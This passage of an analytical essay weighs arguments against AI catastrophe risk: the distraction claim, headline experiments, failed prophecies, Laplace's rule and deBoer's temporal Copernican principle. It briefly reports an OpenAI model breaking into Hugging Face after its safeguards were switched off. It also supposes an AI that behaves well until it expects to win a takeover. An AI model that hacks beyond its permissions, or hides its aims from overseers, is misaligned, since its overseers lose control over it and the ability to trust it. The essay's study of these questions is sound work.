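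Much of this may be accurate as sociology. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread the idea of AI catastrophe, built an online community with odd habits. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* recounts that he deleted a user's post about a future AI that tortures people who failed to help create it, because the idea was giving members nightmares. He also wrote a 122-chapter Harry Potter story about rational thinking. But the article says explicitly that these details are not meant to dismiss him. People who take up a strange idea before anyone else are often strange themselves, whether or not the idea turns out to be right.

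Bender and her co-authors also argue that doomers and boosters are two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI will inevitably become autonomous and powerful. The two groups do share premise 1 (AI that surpasses people at the work that confers power), but sharing it doesn't make either of them wrong. Bender rejects that premise. She and her co-authors quote their book *The AI Con*, which says the evidence for the scenarios is thin or even "nonexistent". If they can show that, they don't need the comparison with religion.

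In an El Español interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says she doubts the technology partly because people imagine a mind behind a chatbot's words. They are used to language that comes from minds, she says, and companies encourage the illusion by having the program call itself "I". This explains well why users overestimate chatbots, but it is less relevant to whether AI could cause a catastrophe, since a program can break into a computer whether or not it has a mind.

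The West Coast Stat Views post comes closer to disputing a premise. It traces the fear to a science-fiction convention, found in a 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke, in which any system that becomes complex enough suddenly wakes up with a survival instinct. Anyone who believes that complexity alone produces instincts should find this embarrassing. But premise 3 (keeping power helps achieve most goals) doesn't depend on an instinct. A critic would still have to show that trained systems don't seek power as a means to their goals, or that people can easily train them not to.

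### When the source of a claim matters

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim true or false by its origin. For example, Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also led a lodge of occultists who practiced sex magic, but an engineer who wanted to know whether Parsons's rocket fuel worked still had to test it by burning some.

But Parsons could hand over the fuel. When someone asks others to take her word for something, her interests and her past accuracy are evidence. Suppose a woman testifies that a driver went through a red light. The jury should care that she is suing the driver and has misidentified cars before. If she plays a recording from her dashboard camera, the lawsuit matters much less. The jury may still ask whether she edited the recording, but they can see the light themselves. The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar allowance in *Big bang, low bar*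 (Price, 2024), where he advises decision-makers to filter out attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

Much of what the public heard in September was testimony. Hubinger gave a figure above 10% without a calculation, so it was reasonable to ask what he had to gain, how well he had predicted AI before, and whether colleagues outside his circle agreed. Ball complains that hardly any journalist asked how Hubinger had reached the number. He also describes a CNN interview in which Coxon, asked how AI could lead to extinction, told viewers to think about the recent hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball says he could have come up with that himself. This is a good point against people who defer to insiders, because an insider's years at the company add little to a case that rests on an event everyone has read about.

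The other half of Ball's complaint is about who gets treated as an expert. He quotes Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists greet people from the industry with amazement, whether they are boosters or doomers, and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. This is a fair complaint about television, especially on premise 4 (people fail to correct the system in time), where a scholar of regulation may know more than a programmer. But a wider panel of experts would still have to discuss whether the premises are true. Ball is also wrong to count Hinton's opinions on machine consciousness against him. They are part of Hinton's record and may be wrong, as most cognitive scientists apparently think, but he could be wrong about what an AI feels and still be right about what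 it might do.

One passage in Ball's September essay does engage with a premise. It discusses the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the model was never out of control, since its operators could have turned it off at any time "had they been paying attention". This usefully corrects headlines about an AI that had "gone rogue" and puts the responsibility back on OpenAI. But it does little to weaken premise 4, because not paying attention is one way people might fail to correct a dangerous system.

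### The Distraction Argument

Ball is mainly concerned that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes, copyright violations and AI-generated images of child abuse. Bender made the same complaint to the BBC. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces her remarks that the companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, sees discrimination by algorithms and the concentration of power in a few companies as among the neglected problems.

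Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this out as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
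   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from those harms.

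ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably caused both the rise in investment and much of the worry about AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think executives are prominent in the debate because of the power and money they already had. Academics, politicians and others signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside executives.

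They find the other two effects less well supported. Companies also talk about present problems. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline for further testing. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be hard to explain if the company wanted everyone to discuss those risks. Politicians have also acted on present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current issues but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

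Premise 2 assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, since a frightened public may want more regulation of every kind. Futrelle (2026) responds to the alarm in that way in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a piece for the left-wing magazine *The Nation* that calls for both fear and aggressive regulation. Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported" overall, though they accept that there can be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but a waste of effort for someone worried about superintelligence.

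Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the evaluation, works at the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to ask which evidence the evaluation might have left out, but not to reject it, since readers can check the premises for themselves. The evaluation has two weaknesses. First, most of its political examples date from 2023 and 2024. By September 2026, it took only days after a resignation for Senator Sanders to promise a bill to pause AI development, and MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina* reports Gebru's complaint that the gap between a technical announcement and a Sanders bill keeps shrinking. The fourth effect is therefore more plausible now than when the evaluation was written. Second, attention to present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction. To find out, researchers need to compare people who have heard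 such talk with similar people who haven't.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made this comparison in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for gender and political ideology. Each participant joined only one experiment.

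They assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely this is within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

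The existential headlines frightened people a little, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
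| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look like discoveries by luck. Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one of those six is statistically clear. The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction. Its p-value just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it would be wrong to ignore the result, but the larger third study used the same scale and found a small rise. All the groups in that study also considered AI more capable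 of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people care less about deepfakes and discrimination, at least right after seeing five headlines. The experiments don't show what months of such coverage would do, and all of them took place two years before Coxon's post. Participants also only rated dangers. A person can raise every rating at once, but a legislature can't spend the same week on both superintelligence and deepfakes, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the result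 when it cites the study to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

A researcher might compare how legislative committees divided their hearings before and after September 2026, or look at what happened to grants for work on algorithmic bias when donors turned to extinction risk. Even a clear finding of distraction would be about priorities and wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe.

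People who call the warnings a distraction usually assume that catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance of extinction were 10%, a parliament could spend half its time on it without being distracted. Price makes this objection to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and accused those who did of fearmongering. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise to judge this one unlikely enough. His principle doesn't determine how to divide a budget, and he wants people to work on both present risks and possible catastrophes.

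*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and other near-term dangers. The committee said that catastrophic risks were less likely than these but that it couldn't rule them out. Its advice on priorities depends on that estimate, so a critic who disagrees with the advice can ask how the committee arrived at the estimate.

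## Failed prophecies and ordinary times

A committee that calls catastrophic risks less likely than cyberattacks needs some basis for that estimate, and many people base theirs on the past. Some point out that predictions of doom have always failed. Others argue that nearly everyone who ever lived has lived in ordinary times, so people alive today should expect to as well. People can use either of these continuity arguments to set a prior probability of catastrophe without knowing anything about AI.

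### A success rate of zero

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued from failed prophecies in his March 2017 *Scientific American* column, "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet". He cited "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions", but only at the end, after four arguments about AI itself. For example, he said that the scenarios need a long chain of ifs, any of which could fail, and that AI had developed slowly enough for people to build in checks. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. The argument from failed predictions may have lasted so well because, unlike some of the others, it doesn't need checking again as AI improves.

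James Lewis relies much more heavily on the record of failed predictions in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The *New Republic* announced in 1964 that an age of famine had begun, but obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth couldn't sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. In 2019 a pundit said that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed seven million over three years.

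The last example is a strange choice, because Lewis counts it as a panic that proved wrong even though a pandemic arrived within about a year of the prediction. Governments reported seven million deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic therefore killed perhaps half as many people as the pundit had predicted, or more. Lewis's list also includes the zombie apocalypse, which no serious person forecast.

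Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks was a real existential threat that governments have reduced by dismantling weapons. By his own account, then, people have been right at least once to fear that a technology could end civilization, and his record contains only false panics because he leaves this case out.

### The trouble with coffee

Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI catastrophe to old fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. In 2024 a long thread on X recounted the history of the coffee panic, and Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had heard this kind of argument so often from people he respected that he tried to work out what valid argument they could have in mind.

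Alexander first considers the principle that most technologies turn out fine. But people also bring up overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps they mean that the world has never ended, so prophecies of doom have a terrible record. But the people who feared overpopulation didn't claim that everyone would die, and nobody thought that coffee would end the world. Some prophecies of mass death have also come true, and he lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

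Alexander then notices that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell often cites Rutherford's remark that atomic power was moonshine. Alexander had found this a useful warning against overconfidence, but it looks much like the argument about coffee, since both offer a single case in which somebody was wrong.

A single case can refute someone who claims complete certainty, but hardly anyone does. Alexander points out that meeting a lottery winner wouldn't make you more hopeful about the lottery. A case may also be meant to bring to mind many other false alarms, such as the scares over marijuana and violent video games, but it is just as easy to think of dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. To use the false alarms as evidence, someone would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander places that task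 somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

His last attempt treats the case as a sample. Suppose someone tells you that Russia has good tanks. If they went looking for facts in Russia's favor, this should hardly change your estimate of who will win the war in Ukraine, since they were bound to find one. If they picked an aspect of the war at random, it should change your estimate a little. Nobody picked coffee at random from everything people have ever feared, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

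Alexander gives up a bit too soon here. Many people take AI risk seriously mainly because so many others do, and the coffee story is a reasonable reply to them because it shows that many people can worry about something harmless. This weakens one piece of evidence for the catastrophe claim but gives no reason to think the claim is false.

The alarm about coffee may have been justified. Kings worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander mentions in a footnote that they did. Charles II tried to close England's coffeehouses in 1675 but backed down within two weeks. On July 12, 1789, Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, and two days later a crowd took the Bastille.

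In a 2025 essay, algon33 extends the point to other warnings that people now laugh at. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory, much as Socrates had feared. Parents in the 1980s worried that *Dungeons & Dragons* would make devils seem normal to their children, and hardly anyone now finds it strange when the hero of a game is a devil. algon33 admits that the prophets got many details wrong and most of these changes were worth having.

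The obvious objection is that algon33 hand-picked the cases. He wrote the skeptic's speech that he then refutes, and its examples are changes so large that people still remember them. In the 1890s doctors warned that cycling would give women "bicycle face", a permanently strained expression. Few people now remember this warning because nothing came of it, and the essay doesn't mention it. algon33 also scores the predictions generously, stating as fact the disputed claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. But the objection about hand-picked cases applies equally to Lewis's list of panics.

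### What fifty failures are worth

Suppose a historian collected every serious prediction that the world would end by a certain date, found 50, and confirmed that all of them had failed. What is the chance that the next one comes true?

The answer isn't zero. A coin that lands heads three times in a row can still land tails. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this kind of problem in the eighteenth century, the *rule of succession*. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of success of

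1/(*n* + 2).

For 50 failures this is 1/52, or about 2%.

The rule assumes that before seeing any results, you know nothing about how often such predictions come true, so every frequency from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. Averaged over all those frequencies, the probability of 50 failures in a row is 1/51, and of 51 in a row, 1/52. Dividing the second by the first gives a 51/52 probability that a run of 50 failures continues, which leaves a 1/52 probability that the next prediction comes true.

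A prior of 2%, or odds of 1 to 51, is low, but ordinary evidence can raise it considerably. If something about the AI warnings, such as the number of people who build the systems and share the worry, were five times as likely for a true prediction as for a false one, the odds would rise to 5 to 51, or about 9%. That is close to Evan Hubinger's figure. The factor of five is invented, and Newport would say that the right number is close to 1, which would leave the probability at about 2%. But skeptics who start with Laplace's rule have to argue about this number, unlike those who start at zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

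The rule also has weaknesses that cast doubt on the 2% estimate. With no past cases, it gives the first prophet a 50% chance of being right, which is absurd. That starting assumption matters less as cases accumulate, but the estimate then depends on how many failed predictions a historian counts. A list of 1,000 would give 0.1%. The preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when this didn't happen his followers settled on October 22. A historian could count that as one failure or two. She also has to decide whether Miller, who worked from the Book of Daniel, belongs in the same list as someone who worked from a computer model. If she includes him, she can extend the list almost indefinitely and make the estimate as small as she likes.

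### A record that only survivors can read

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will always find zero, because if humanity had died out in 1350 or 1962, no historian would be around to record that the prophecy had come true. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only survivors can look back at the record.

Suppose civilization has a 1% chance of dying out each century on 1,000 planets, and a 50% chance on another 1,000. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets and one of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all 905 find no extinctions in their past, and a columnist on the dangerous planet might write that every prediction of apocalypse has failed. Survivors are certain to find a clean record on either kind of planet, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence about how dangerous their planet is.

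But if you wake up on one of those 905 planets and don't know which kind it is, you should bet heavily that it's a safer one, since the safer planets outnumber the dangerous one by 904 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, because he would be dead, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Perhaps humanity should likewise conclude from its survival that the risks it faced were not very high.

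The disagreement is about whether you can treat your own existence as something that might not have happened. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he could have calculated his chances in advance and then been surprised to survive. Nobody could have done the same for humanity before human history began. Philosophers still dispute whether this difference matters. Even on the interpretation that favors the skeptic, survival is evidence only about the dangers humanity has already faced.

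The selection effect can excuse a failed prediction only if nobody would have been left to confirm it had it come true. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Billions would have survived to confirm that prediction, so its failure is ordinary evidence that prophets like him exaggerate, and it should worry anyone who shares his methods.

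### Smaller disasters and near misses

A skeptic can partly repair the argument by counting events that leave witnesses. For many dangers, small versions are more common than large ones. If plagues capable of killing everyone were common, plagues that killed half of everyone should have been more common still, and the survivors would have written about them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, according to *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium. Written history contains many horrors, but none that came close to killing everyone. That absence is informative, because there would still be historians if the worst events had been considerably worse.

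How well the repair works for AI depends on whether AI disasters, like asteroids, come in a range of sizes, with many small ones for every large one. An AI that wants to take control might behave well until it expects to win, as Agent-4's successors do in *AI 2027*. In that case, there would be no smaller takeovers to count. But real systems have already done things their developers never wanted, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, so a series of smaller accidents may be forming.

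Near misses can also be studied, because people survive them. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. Both count as zeros in a list of disasters. But if each had, for illustration, a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was 19%, and humanity was less safe in those years than the zeros suggest. Anyone who counts near misses should also ask why disaster was avoided. The 1983 episode is alarming if Petrov was lucky, but somewhat reassuring if the Soviet system could generally rely on officers like him.

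All of this still leaves the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule extends to any period. After *n* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Here is the chance of human extinction in the next ten years, calculated from the same happy fact that it hasn't occurred yet:

| Years counted | Number of years | Chance of extinction in the next ten |
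|---|---|---|
| Since modern humans appeared | 250,000 | 0.004% |
| Since the first atomic bomb | 81 | 11% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 67% |

The last figure is ridiculous because, with only four years of data, it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. The first has far more data behind it, but in nearly all of those years people couldn't have destroyed the world. It is a reasonable figure for natural dangers (if one sets aside the selection effect), but it tells us little about new technologies. The middle row uses a more suitable reference class but has too little data to be worth much. A person can change her prior by a factor of thousands by choosing a different row, so she should explain her choice.

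People who fear an AI catastrophe can also choose a reference class that favors their view. The Neanderthals, the Denisovans and every other human species that was still alive when *Homo sapiens* evolved have since disappeared, so the class "species that met a more capable rival" has a very high base rate of extinction. A skeptic will object that AI isn't a species, but comparing AI to coffee is open to the same kind of objection.

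### Why the prophecies keep coming

Landau-Taylor uses the historical record more carefully than Lewis. To explain why so many people have expected technology to destroy civilization, he first asks when they began to expect it. In his telling, the public had no such fear during the Industrial Revolution. A few nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but most people took no notice. The fear spread suddenly after the First World War and has persisted since, focused in turn on bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

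He argues that each popular case follows much the same course. Intellectuals describe something that really would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, relying on looser assumptions that they still state. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the claims.

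Unlike Lewis, he doesn't infer from this that AI is harmless. He writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately, and he grants that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, so that civilization is surely closer to ruin than it was in 1918. But he thinks people who warn about AI leap from the claim that superhuman AI could destroy humanity to the claim that it will arrive soon, and that the graphs and surveys they offer to connect the two prove very little. This objection concerns the timing of premise 1 (AI that surpasses people at the work that confers power), so measurements of what AI can do are directly relevant to it.

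Landau-Taylor's history also shows how hard it is to judge a prophecy. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that European civilization would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air power. The war came seven years later, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that new weapons like tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin's prediction was wrong about the end of civilization, but it was a fairly good reason to fear another war and to fear for the cities.

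Another difficulty is that when people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm afterward. Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with defeating pollution, but adds that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory in the 1970s. He also mentions that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It did so largely because scientists had raised the alarm and governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. If the historian with her 50 failed predictions doesn't check for such cases, she will count some successful warnings as evidence against warning people.

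Doomsayers can abuse the excuse that their warnings worked by claiming credit for every disaster that fails to occur. To use it honestly, they have to name what somebody did to prevent the disaster and show that the warning led to it. Ehrlich can't do this for the famines he predicted, because high-yield wheat and rice did much to prevent them, and plant breeders had started developing those crops well before his book came out.

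*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Archie McKenzie, 2023) reports that Ehrlich has maintained that his only mistake was the dates. McKenzie compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky and borrows a question from Stewart Brand, a former Ehrlich supporter, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before a prophet admits that his reason was wrong. McKenzie predicts that Yudkowsky will never admit it. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten in 2027 or 2028, but their arrival won't prove him wrong, because he allowed for the possibility that they would survive. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky has made a point of not giving dates for superhuman AI. That may be honest uncertainty, but it also makes him hard to prove wrong.

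Brand's question is a good one for anyone who warns about AI, and the observer selection effect doesn't rule out a possible answer, because people would still be alive to see that superhuman AI had not arrived. Suppose one theory gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and a rival theory gives it 20%. If 2040 passes without it, the odds on the first theory relative to the second fall to a quarter of what they were. The members of the AI Futures Project have published median forecasts, so readers can hold them to account this way. Yudkowsky could at least name the year when the absence of superhuman AI would start to count against his view.

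Whether prophets ever admit they were wrong matters because people act on their predictions. McKenzie links the panic about overpopulation to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. Someone who is wrong about AI could also do a lot of harm, for instance by persuading governments to hold back research that would have produced new medicines.

### The temporal Copernican principle

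Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't at the center of the planetary system, and astronomers have since learned to distrust any theory that gives humanity a special place. The essayist Freddie deBoer thinks people should be just as suspicious of any theory that says they live at a special time. He calls this the "temporal Copernican principle" and accuses many people of violating it, including Yudkowsky, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Scott Alexander.

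DeBoer supports it with arithmetic, which Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumes they will last another 50,000, which he considers conservative. He calculates that a long life of 100 years covers 0.33% of that 300,000-year total, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it included the most important period in history. Alexander points out that the correct figure is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The correction strengthens deBoer's argument, since it makes the coincidence ten times more remarkable.

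Alexander objects that the principle gives the wrong answer about past events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in the Petrov incident of 1983, or perhaps the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Out of 300,000 years of human history, that moment fell within deBoer's lifetime or shortly before it. This is not very surprising, because a weapon that could end civilization was always more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in any given century of the Stone Age.

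The reason is that different kinds of events spread themselves over history in different ways. Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes three:

| Events spread evenly over | Example | Chance that the greatest one so far falls in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Asteroid strikes | 0.03% |
| People | Great playwrights | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | Inventions | About 15% |

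The chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people there are, so deBoer's method is right for asteroids. The number of playwrights does depend on population, and about 7% of all the people ever born are alive now. Inventions depend on wealth and on earlier inventions. The world economy has grown from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion since deBoer was born, so about two-thirds of all economic growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander thinks this share is too high, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 matters more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. He gets about 20% when he counts proportional growth instead, and settles on about 15% after a similar calculation with productivity.

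Alexander then moves from inventions to transformations of the whole economy. He uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a "singularity" as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two of those, so he doubles his 15% and gets a prior of about 30% that another falls within a given modern lifetime. As a rough check, he notes that the last one happened three or four lifetimes ago.

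This is a better method than deBoer's, but its answer is uncertain. Alexander's figures run from 15% to 66% depending on how he measures progress, and the doubling rests on just two events. He also has to assume that revolutions arrive in proportion to growth. DeBoer has said that technological progress slowed in the middle of the twentieth century, and if he is right, recent decades may deserve a smaller share than Alexander gives them. More importantly, a 30% prior for an economic revolution is not a 30% prior for a catastrophe, since the industrial revolution did not cause human extinction.

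DeBoer's most persuasive argument is historical and doesn't depend on the arithmetic. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he writes that people in every era have believed theirs was the decisive one, and that each prophet thinks he is the exception because he is smarter than all the others. His grimmest example is from southern Africa in the 1850s, where a teenage Xhosa girl prophesied that her people would be rid of the British if they killed their cattle. They killed the cattle, and many of them starved. Newport argued much the same about the Rationalists, and it is a fair reason to discount a feeling of living in a decisive era. Alexander would answer that people are also prone to ignore frightening things, and that nobody knows which bias is bigger.

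DeBoer adds that tomorrow will be more or less like today, which he calls "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". That is true of tomorrow, but the same essay lists changes over longer periods that impress him. Within 25 years of going on general sale, the car had remade the American landscape, and anyone on a hilltop at night could see what electricity had done to the town below. An American who followed the temporal Copernican principle in 1890 would have expected neither. DeBoer replies that those changes were visible, and he asks AI's enthusiasts to show him comparable ones. That is a sensible demand to make of someone selling software, but a less sensible way to decide whether to worry about an event that nobody could reverse once it was visible.

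### Counting people instead of years

The 7% in Alexander's table is the share of all people ever born who would have been alive for the end of the world if it came tomorrow. Being alive for it would therefore not be an astonishing coincidence, and Alexander compares the figure with the chance of being born in North America, which is about the same. He says this doesn't mean the world has a 7% chance of ending in your lifetime, although he later offers 7% as a very tentative guess at that too. The end might be millions of years away, after trillions more births, in which case people alive today would not have lived anywhere near it.

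Laplace's rule shows more directly how the choice of unit affects the estimated risk of extinction. If each past year counts as one trial that humanity survived, the chance of extinction in the next 80 years, about a lifetime, is 80 in about 250,000, or 0.03%. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, and about 130 million more are born each year. If each birth counts as one trial instead, the next 80 years contain about 10 billion more trials, and the chance of extinction is about 8%, more than 200 times larger.

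A similar idea, the *Doomsday Argument*, goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. It assumes that you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. You would then have a 95% chance of not being among the first 5%, so the total will probably stay below about 2.3 trillion. At the present birth rate, humanity would reach that number in about 17,000 years. Many philosophers think the argument must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where. Even for those who accept it, the argument is not a reason to expect human extinction this century.

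The right unit to count depends on what causes the danger. Years are right for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but people, or better still inventions, are more suitable for dangers that people create, so deBoer's tiny figure is the wrong prior for AI. The 8% isn't a serious estimate either, because births don't cause extinction.

Alexander, who says he hates this style of reasoning, thinks evidence should quickly override any prior of this kind. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but a baby who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should discard that number at once. The temporal Copernican principle fails in the same way when someone uses it to avoid looking at the evidence.

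### A wager on a normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer offered to put money on ordinary times. He would bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy within three years, with the winner to be paid on February 14, 2029, according to the offer as a reader quoted it on Astral Codex Ten. He chose economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can argue endlessly about what counts as AGI. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a site where people trade on predictions with play money, reproduces the terms. There are 17 conditions, and deBoer loses if even one of them fails. They include these:

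| Measure | What deBoer needs on February 14, 2029 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| GDP after inflation, compared with February 2026 | Between 30% lower and 35% higher |
| S&P 500 share index, compared with February 2026 | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Employment in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
| Jobs in each official occupational category | No category down by 50% or more |
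| Income share of the top 1% | Below 35% |

Alexander declined the three-year version and made a counteroffer. He replied that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much, but that he would take the same bet for 2036. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), which quotes this reply, describes the counteroffer as a conditional acceptance. In an interview on February 18, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called it a case of motte-and-bailey, which means making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one under pressure. At that point the two had not agreed on a bet.

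The accusation is only partly fair. DeBoer had in mind predictions like those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about huge job losses within a few years. Those predictions weren't Alexander's, and because his median is the early 2030s, he has no reason to bet on early 2029. But DeBoer understandably expected him to take the shorter bet, because he helped write a scenario with 2027 in its title, in which AI is running a gigantic industrial build-up by the end of 2028.

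Later in 2026 Alexander gave forecasts that help explain his refusal. Readers on Astral Codex Ten quote him as giving a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it would actually be doing half of them less than three years later. One reader multiplied the two and got about a 6% chance of this happening by 2030. Alexander also said he gives some probability to very late dates because he might be wrong about everything, and because of a rule of thumb he calls "Nothing Ever Happens". This is deBoer's principle, which Alexander treats as one consideration among several.

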